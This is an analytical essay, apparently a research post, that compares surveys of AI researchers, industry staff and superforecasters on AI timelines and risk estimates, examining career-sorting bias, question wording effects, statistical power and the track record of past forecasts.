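In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes, with a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. They also gave a higher median to outcomes that are good on balance, at 30% compared with 25%. Both groups had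 a median of 5% on the separate questions about human extinction.

Answers differed more by where respondents had studied than by whether they worked in academia or industry. Respondents who graduated in Asia gave a median probability of extinction of 10%, compared with 5% for those who graduated in North America or Europe.

Two groups can have the same median and still disagree, especially when many people give the same round number. Suppose 40% of academics answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it. If the shares in industry are 32%, 20% and 48%, both medians are 5%, even though a noticeably larger share of industry researchers is worried. We would also see equal medians if some worried researchers joined companies and a similar number avoided them.

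Grace and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% of whom were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The questions differ, but there is no sign here that professors are more pessimistic than ESPAI's mix of academic and industry researchers.

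### Timelines

Grace and colleagues also checked whether respondents' HLMI dates varied with their demographic traits, and found no significant association for most traits. They list region of study as an exception, but not workplace. They publish forecast curves by region, years in the field and citations, but don't give separate HLMI dates for academics and industry researchers.

To put a number on the difference, we have to go back to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They ran a regression on 289 people's forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, which estimates how the forecasts vary with one trait while holding others constant. The paper describes the outcome as the log of the year to which a person gave a 50% chance, but it must be the log of the number of years until then, because the intercept in one model is 4.2, which corresponds to 67 years. The log of a calendar year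 such as 2060 is about 7.6.

When the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient *b* translates into a ratio:

academics' wait ÷ other researchers' wait = exp(*b*).

Two of the models included workplace.

| Other traits in the model | Coefficient for academic workplace (standard error) | Academics' wait compared with others' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, conference, familiarity with AI safety | 0.087 (0.174) | 9% longer | 22% shorter to 53% longer |
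| The same, plus demographics, question wording and expected impact | 0.176 (0.177) | 19% longer | 16% shorter to 69% longer |

If researchers outside academia expected to wait 41 years, matching the survey's overall date of 2060, the second model would put the academics' date at 2068, with an interval from 2054 to 2088. The data are therefore compatible with academics expecting human-level AI anywhere from six years sooner to 28 years later than those outside academia, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups agree.

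The coefficient may also understate the gap between people who work only in universities and people who work only in companies, which is the gap that matters for career sorting. It compares people who have an academic post with the roughly one in five who don't, so professors with a second job in industry count as academics. They made up at least 15 of every 80 responding academics. If they answer like other company researchers, the measured gap is about a fifth too small.

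Adjusting for other traits could understate the bias in a survey that misses company researchers. These researchers might have shorter timelines partly because they know more about AI safety, and the regression would remove that part of the difference. But the survey's bias depends on the whole difference, whatever its cause.

A survey with the same mix of respondents would need about 2,300 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% gap. The 2023 ESPAI came fairly close, with 1,714. If every respondent's workplace were known, the interval would shrink to about 15% either way, or three to four years on ESPAI's 24-year forecast. The published check may have used far fewer people. The curves by citation count, for example, use only 229. If 18% of a group that size worked in industry, it included about 41 industry researchers, and the check could easily have missed a ten-year gap.

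### Worries and attitudes

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked about attitudes instead of dates and probabilities. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

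Company and university researchers also differed slightly when asked what worried them most about AI. Among company researchers, 7% named hype and 9% named the effect on jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of university researchers. About 2% of university researchers named the environment, and almost no company researchers did. Only 3% of the whole sample named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between the sectors on it.

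Among researchers who doubted that AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it inevitable. If company researchers worry more about hype than university researchers do, they may include more sceptics, or they may see more of the marketing. The first explanation would count slightly against the idea that companies are full of believers.

Small differences between sectors can look larger in press coverage. Tech Brew (2025) covered the team's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and contrasted people in the AI industry with academics on whether companies should be free to train models on public data. The 2026 paper gives figures for one of the possible answers, that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, which 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers chose. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude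 that the two sectors did not differ significantly.

### Safety researchers as a separate group

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people and split them into academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. Most of the 1,090 people invited were NeurIPS authors, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

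Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
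| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and industry professionals are within about 0.3 points of each other on all five. Safety researchers stand well apart from both.

Field counts only 18 people in industry and 10 in safety, and some of them probably skipped these questions, because the averages fit 14 and seven answers. With 14 industry answers, the margin of error on a difference from academics is about 0.7 points, more than twice the largest such difference in the table. Academics and safety researchers differ by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, which is unlikely to be chance even with seven safety researchers. But most of those seven had joined a fellowship on AI safety, so it is not surprising that they were worried.

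Field also asked how soon people wanted AGI, and 36% of those in industry wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. If the industry group had 14 members, 36% is five people, and the difference would disappear if two of them had answered differently.

Participants chose whichever of the three categories best described their current work, so a safety researcher at Anthropic would probably have chosen "AI safety researcher". The industry average would then leave out some of the most worried people in industry. Grouping participants by employer would make the industry group more worried on average, even with the same answers.

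### Whether current methods can produce AGI

In the survey for the 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The field therefore seems to reject the labs' view of progress.

The figure combines all 475 respondents, so it doesn't show whether members in companies disagreed with members in universities. Suppose all 475 were academics. If companies employ 39% of the field, most of the field would still share the academics' view unless fewer than one in ten company researchers agreed with it. If companies employ 68%, the view would lose its majority if fewer than 38% of company researchers agreed. So the result could reverse, but only if companies employ a large share of the field and their researchers think very differently from academics.

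In Field's survey, only 27% of participants agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and industry professionals were no more convinced than academics. The survey included very few industry professionals, so this is only a hint about whether the two groups differ.

The AAAI question is also a poor guide to timelines. Someone who expects AGI in five years from larger models combined with a few new ideas could truthfully answer that scaling current approaches is unlikely to be enough. Respondents must decide for themselves how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach". In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Many researchers may believe both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it.

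### Why "industry" is a poor proxy for frontier labs

An engineer who maintains a bank's fraud detector and a researcher who trains OpenAI's largest model both work in industry, but beliefs about AI much more plausibly influence who takes the second job. Surveys that group the two together therefore provide little evidence on whether people with short timelines gather at frontier labs.

A very large gap between frontier labs and universities could exist without showing up in any of these surveys. Suppose one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier lab and expects HLMI 20 years earlier than everyone else, while the other nine give the same answers as academics. The industry average would then be two years earlier than the academic average, and the median would barely move. In the 2019 regression, a two-year difference would be a coefficient of about 0.05, which is less than a third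 of the standard error.

Such samples probably also contain very few lab researchers. If one in ten industry respondents works at a lab, Field's industry group contained one or two lab researchers, and a group of 41 in ESPAI would have contained four.

None of the surveys by Grace, Zhang, O'Donovan, Field and their colleagues reports results for frontier-lab staff separately, and neither does the AAAI result. The closest substitute is the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which suggest a gap between lab researchers and academics but don't measure it in years or percentage points. METR's productivity survey and the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" contain no timelines or risk estimates.

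Chief executives' public forecasts are a poor way to fill this gap. There are only a handful of chief executives, and they speak to investors, customers and possible recruits as well as to people who want an honest estimate. Their employees face different pressures and disagree with one another, as the debates and resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic show. According to Tech Brew, O'Donovan and colleagues complained in their first report that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Treating an executive's forecast as the view of several thousand staff would hide the same variety within a company.

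### How much the wording of a question matters

All these differences can be compared with the effect of question wording. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 875 people who were given probabilities and asked for years put HLMI 17 years away in aggregate, while the 837 who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

A computer assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have held almost the same beliefs before they read the question. The 17-year difference is therefore much firmer evidence than any comparison of workplaces, because people choose where they work. It is also about twice the eight-year gap that the 2019 regression suggests between academics and others, although the upper end of that regression's interval is above 17 years.

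Zhang and colleagues found the same effect. Their coefficient for being given probabilities was −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195. They describe this as a 57% shorter wait, but that reads the coefficient directly as a percentage. The exact conversion is 43% shorter, with an interval from 17% to 61%. They warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested. But the wording effect also appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody has established why it happens or which wording gives better forecasts.

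Wording has an even larger effect. Some ESPAI respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans, instead of every *task*. Their combined date was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know how much of the difference comes from wording alone. People asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

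Risk estimates were steadier, with 41% to 51% of respondents putting the risk above 10% across the three versions of the extinction question. Members of the public can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

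*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists both selection and framing as weaknesses of expert surveys. They affect comparisons between academic and industry researchers differently. If a survey assigns two wordings at random, about half of each group should receive each one. The wording then makes the overall date hard to interpret but need not create a gap between the groups. In a small group, however, the split can be uneven by chance. If 24 of 40 company researchers received the wording that produces earlier dates, their average would be nearly two years earlier than with an even split.

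Comparing different surveys is much riskier. If one team asked lab staff to name years and another asked academics to give probabilities, the two groups' answers could appear to differ by 17 years even if they agreed completely. AI Impacts has kept all its wordings and almost all its questions the same from round to round so that it can measure changes over time.

Those changes are large enough to cause the same kind of error. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between surveys, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

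Opinions about what to do may have moved as well. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, so the rise could partly be another effect of wording. But comparing lab staff surveyed now with academics surveyed in 2023 will also pick up the effect of three years of news, not only the difference between workplaces.

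## What forecaster and superforecaster panels say

Comparing respondents by workplace can show that two groups disagree, but not which one to believe. Organisers of forecaster panels choose respondents for their past accuracy rather than for publications or a job in AI.

### Selecting people by their record

Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament on world politics sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website whose operator adds its best users to the pool.

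This method works only if accuracy is more than luck. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu describe growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so that people with an accurate record tend to stay accurate.

Forecasting tournaments rank people after the events have happened, so opinions about AI don't directly affect who becomes a superforecaster, though they may affect where people choose to work. A superforecaster panel therefore avoids career sorting, but it could still lean one way on AI if the habits that help people win tournaments also influence their timelines.

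Caution might be such a habit. Suppose a tournament asks whether various changes will happen within a year, and 10% of them do. Scorers often penalize a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A cautious forecaster who always says 10% then beats a bolder one who always says 30%, with an average penalty of 0.09 against 0.13. But if the next set of questions is about a fast-moving technology and half of the changes happen, the bolder forecaster does better, with a penalty of 0.29 against 0.41.

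Superforecasters built their records on fairly short-range questions, as Hadshar notes, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to AI in 2050. In a normal distribution, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected advantage on a new kind of question is

advantage = ρ × 2.4 standard deviations,

where ρ is the correlation between accuracy on the old questions and accuracy on the new ones. With ρ at 0.5, the average superforecaster would do better on AI than about 89% of ordinary entrants. With ρ at 0.1, the figure is only 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs both the XPT and LEAP, found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but those were near-term questions too.

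### The 2022 tournament

The XPT put superforecasters and experts in direct contact. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Four months of discussion had done little to narrow this gap. The two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most strongly on those about AI.

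The AI experts' median is rather imprecise because there were so few of them, and only 23 answered a follow-up survey after the tournament. In a group of that size, a 95% interval for the median runs from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventeenth-lowest, which covers almost half of the group. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.38% and 3%, but the ratio of eight is only a rough estimate.

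The tournament's timelines come from even smaller groups, since most participants answered only some of the questions.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
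| Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. HLMI requires far more than this, so the superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI implies a later date for HLMI, and it is that later date that compares with ESPAI's.

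A median forecast can depend heavily on which experts answer. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median chance of 25% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. In the follow-up survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question and gave a median of 5%. The follow-up also differed in offering no reward for accuracy, and ChatGPT was released while it was under way, though that release would more likely have raised the estimate than lowered it. The five who chose to answer during the tournament were probably unusual.

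The follow-up also included a question about the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% growth. The AI experts' estimate was 15%, compared with 5% when the question covered the longer period to 2100 and didn't use the label. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so the label apparently raised their estimate by at least ten percentage points. Without the label, their estimate was only two points above the superforecasters'.

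### Why the two sides disagreed

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team, which Hadshar quotes, thought the main difference was between members who extended the trends of the last year or two and members who took a longer view. Those who took the longer view pointed out that AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions about it had failed. More discussion would not necessarily settle this, because both sides already knew about the recent models and the failed predictions but disagreed about which was the better guide.

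The summaries also show that the forecasters drew on expert surveys. One team cited the AI Impacts survey, whose date for HLMI was 2059, as a reason to expect AI sooner. Another wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades. If career sorting makes a survey's date five years too late and a superforecaster gives that date 30% of the weight in a forecast, the bias will make the forecast 1.5 years later. Superforecasters can therefore inherit some of the bias in academic surveys even if they have never worked in a university or a lab.

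### Who is on LEAP

LEAP's expert panel is larger and more varied than the XPT's. Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult, including key technical staff at frontier labs. Of the 339 experts at launch, 277 completed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey about AI in science.

| Group | Members at launch | Employers | Answered Wave 2 |
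|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors | 63 |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors | 60 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Think tanks and similar organisations | 97 |

Hand-picking experts allows a panel to include lab researchers who publish nothing, whom author lists miss. But it also favours people known to the organisers or the policy world. Several of the policy group's best-represented employers, such as Epoch AI, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, specialise in AI, so their staff probably expect more from it than most people do. The group also includes people from Brookings, whose work is much broader, and from AI Now, a prominent critic of the AI industry.

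Members are also volunteers. They agree to frequent surveys over three years, and each of the early ones took the median expert 44 minutes. That commitment may deter the busiest researchers.

Industry members also seem to have been somewhat harder to keep on the panel. The number who answered wave 2 was 75% of the number at launch, compared with 84% for the other three groups combined. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the shortage of industry replies in ESPAI.

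The five companies in the table differ slightly from the usual list of frontier labs. The table includes Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips others use to train their models, and leaves out xAI. Employees of the five companies make up 20 of LEAP's experts, or 6%.

### What LEAP's comparison of expert groups could detect

Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered many questions, so the excess of 12 is weak evidence of any real difference.

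This result counts against the idea that industry as a whole is much more bullish than academia, and it agrees with the small differences in ESPAI. It is much less informative about frontier labs. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers.

With 57 industry members and 63 computer scientists, the smallest detectable gap between the groups is about half a standard deviation, or five years if timelines have a standard deviation of ten years. But only about a quarter of the industry group works at the five companies. If only they had shorter timelines, they would have to expect AI almost 20 years sooner than everyone else to move the industry average by five years.

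A better test would compare the five companies' staff directly with the computer scientists. If the staff answered at the same rate as the rest of industry, about 15 of them would be in the sample, and the study could reliably detect a very large gap of eight years between labs and universities, but not a gap of three or four years. The comparison would also treat the computer scientists as academics, although only 41 of the 76 are professors and some of the others do research outside universities.

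Another reason LEAP's early questions could hide a gap in timelines is that many of them concern the use of AI, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use it by 2030. A lab researcher who expects HLMI in 2032 and a professor who expects it in 2050 might still agree about how quickly offices adopt new software.

### The scenario question

One of LEAP's first questions came closer to covering the overall pace of progress. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could outperform people at most mental and physical work.

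Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Their average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues at first incorrectly reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave the scenarios.

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a respondent might think rapid progress has a 51% chance of happening and would be obvious to everyone if it did. That respondent might answer 51%, which is their probability, or nearly 100%, which is the vote share they consider most likely.

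To see how far apart the two quantities can be, let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it if it didn't. The vote the respondent should expect on average is

expected vote for "rapid" = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the panel always recognises the right scenario, an answer of 23% implies a 23% probability of the "rapid" scenario. If 90% of the panel choose "rapid" when it happens and 10% choose it when it doesn't, the same answer implies a probability of 16%. If those shares are 80% and 20%, it implies a probability of 5%.

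The Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report by December 2, 2025, less than three weeks after Bouchard's post. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction makes the description of the question accurate, but it doesn't show how many respondents misread the question and gave a probability instead.

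Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. Murphy argued that people may never agree on which scenario came true, so asking about a future vote gives the organisers a definite result to score and reward. Murphy also thought the results could be read as the probability that a scenario best matches reality, as long as the report made that qualification clear.

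Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario describes very capable AI, so offering it as the lowest option could lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reply addresses the lack of a lower option better than it addresses the possible influence on answers. Measuring that influence would require giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios.

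The voting format also makes it harder to see differences between labs and universities. Suppose a lab researcher gives rapid progress a 60% chance and a professor gives it 20%. If both expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, they should answer 56% and 32%, so a 40-point difference in belief appears as a 24-point difference in the survey. This problem affects few of LEAP's questions, most of which are about things that anyone can measure, but those few include the broadest questions about AI progress.

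### LEAP's timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about timelines more directly in Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used METR's time-horizon benchmark, which rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. Respondents forecast when an AI model would first succeed at 80% of tasks that take at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

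Another question concerned AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

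These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, which makes them look closer to ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI than they are. With that chance included, the experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the second question reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but it is fairer to compare with ESPAI's.

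The experts on LEAP thus gave a later date than ESPAI's respondents did in 2023, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. The voting format may explain some of the difference, because a panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040.

In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In Wave 8 of LEAP, their forecasts were two to three years earlier than the experts' on both questions. The people and questions had changed, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did. Another LEAP question gives better evidence because the same people answered it twice. In summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level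 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half in nine months.

Changes in who replied can't explain that shift, because the institute didn't survey a new sample each time. The shift also suggests that superforecasters' lower expectations were at least partly a response to the evidence they had in 2025, not just a fixed temperament.

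The next two waves concerned AI's risks and benefits, and the institute's reports on them give no new dates for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the first, a survey of the panel in May and June. The survey asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures aren't comparable with the XPT's 3% for extinction, because they also include catastrophes that people survive.

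They do show how a belief about timelines can affect a risk estimate. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, someone who accepts both medians should put the overall risk at 3.6% if they give rapid progress a 20% chance, and at 6.8% if they give it a 60% chance. If people who expect rapid progress leave universities for labs, an academic survey could understate the field's risk estimate even if nobody changed jobs because they were worried about AI risk.

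### Economists and AI specialists

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran a separate study between October 2025 and February 2026 on how AI would change the American economy (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

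To find industry participants, Karger and colleagues started with companies that develop frontier models, companies with high-scoring models on public leaderboards, and well-funded AI start-ups. They then picked research and engineering staff at random within each company, whether or not those people had published, which avoids the main weakness of author lists.

The team wrote to 4,866 experts of all kinds, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, a little over half the hourly rate of ESPAI, which paid $50 for a much shorter survey. Among superforecasters, whom the team reached through existing connections, 38 of 54 finished. A panel of superforecasters may therefore represent superforecasters quite well, but the experts surveyed alongside them are a small and unusually willing minority of those invited.

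The economists who replied were younger than those invited, more likely to be European and less likely to be highly cited. Only two of them came from a group of famous economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, but did not adjust the smaller groups.

They used shortened versions of LEAP's three scenarios and again asked which one a panel of experts would consider the best match in 2030. The results appear as probabilities.

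| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The study combines industry and policy specialists as "AI experts", and their forecasts were similar to those of other groups. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 5% and 20%, compared with 7% and 20% for economists. But combining the 27 industry participants with 25 policy specialists could hide a difference between the industry participants and everyone else, and not all of the 27 worked at frontier labs.

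Economists and AI experts differed more about what rapid progress would do. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Without any assumption about the pace of AI, the figures were 2.5% and 3%. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers LEAP's Wave 10 of June and July 2026, reports a similar median expert forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

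Karger and colleagues found far more disagreement within groups than between them. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views about the economic effects of capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of AI researchers, people who join labs may differ from those who stay in universities mainly in how much they expect AI to change the world. A survey that only asks both groups when capable AI will arrive could miss that difference.

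## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Nobody can yet say who is right about 2050, but experts and superforecasters have also made many forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If AI experts know more than other forecasters, they should forecast more accurately both in years when AI progress is slow and in years when it is fast.

A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and on average people score best by giving the probability they really believe. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that XPT participants had assigned to this in 2022:

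- superforecasters, 2.3%: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- domain experts, 8.6%: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

Someone who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly and the superforecasters did slightly worse.

Scores on only the events that happened can't distinguish knowledge from optimism. In a hypothetical set of ten milestones, five are reached. An informed forecaster gave 80% to those five and 20% to the others, while an optimist gave 80% to all ten. Both score 0.04 on the five that are reached. The optimist does worse only on the other five, scoring 0.64 to the informed forecaster's 0.04.

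### The 2022 tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

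Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work well on both. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That is more than five times the gap between the groups, so on these questions combining many forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

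The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
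| Gold-medal standard at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four came from better language models, so anyone who misjudged how fast those models would improve was likely to be wrong on every question. If we count the four as one result of average strength, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

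Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

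This pattern fits AI Impacts' argument that optimists are more likely to enter a field. Two climate questions provide little evidence, and the climate experts were different people from the AI experts. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that the AI experts did better purely because they knew more.

### ESPAI's milestones

ESPAI asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date for feasibility, because the task may have been feasible for some time before anyone tried it.

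Many of the tasks are also too vague to check. One is to write songs indistinguishable from those of hit artists such as Taylor Swift, but listeners differ in what they can distinguish. Another is to code an entire payment processing site from scratch, and people could disagree about how secure and complete it must be. A third is to prove publishable theorems, but whether a theorem is publishable depends on what journals accept.

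One task that is easier to check is fine-tuning an open-source language model, which means training an existing model further for some purpose. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do this without human help by 2028. METR's RE-Bench test includes a similar problem, fine-tuning the older model GPT-2. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on five of the test's seven problems, where 1 is the level of human experts. AI could therefore very probably do the fine-tuning task by then, up to three years before the forecast date.

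The other task was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The 2023 respondents expected most of the other tasks to be done by the 2030s, but this one well after that decade. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for it was about 2054, according to Todd. AI did it in 2026, about 28 years before that date.

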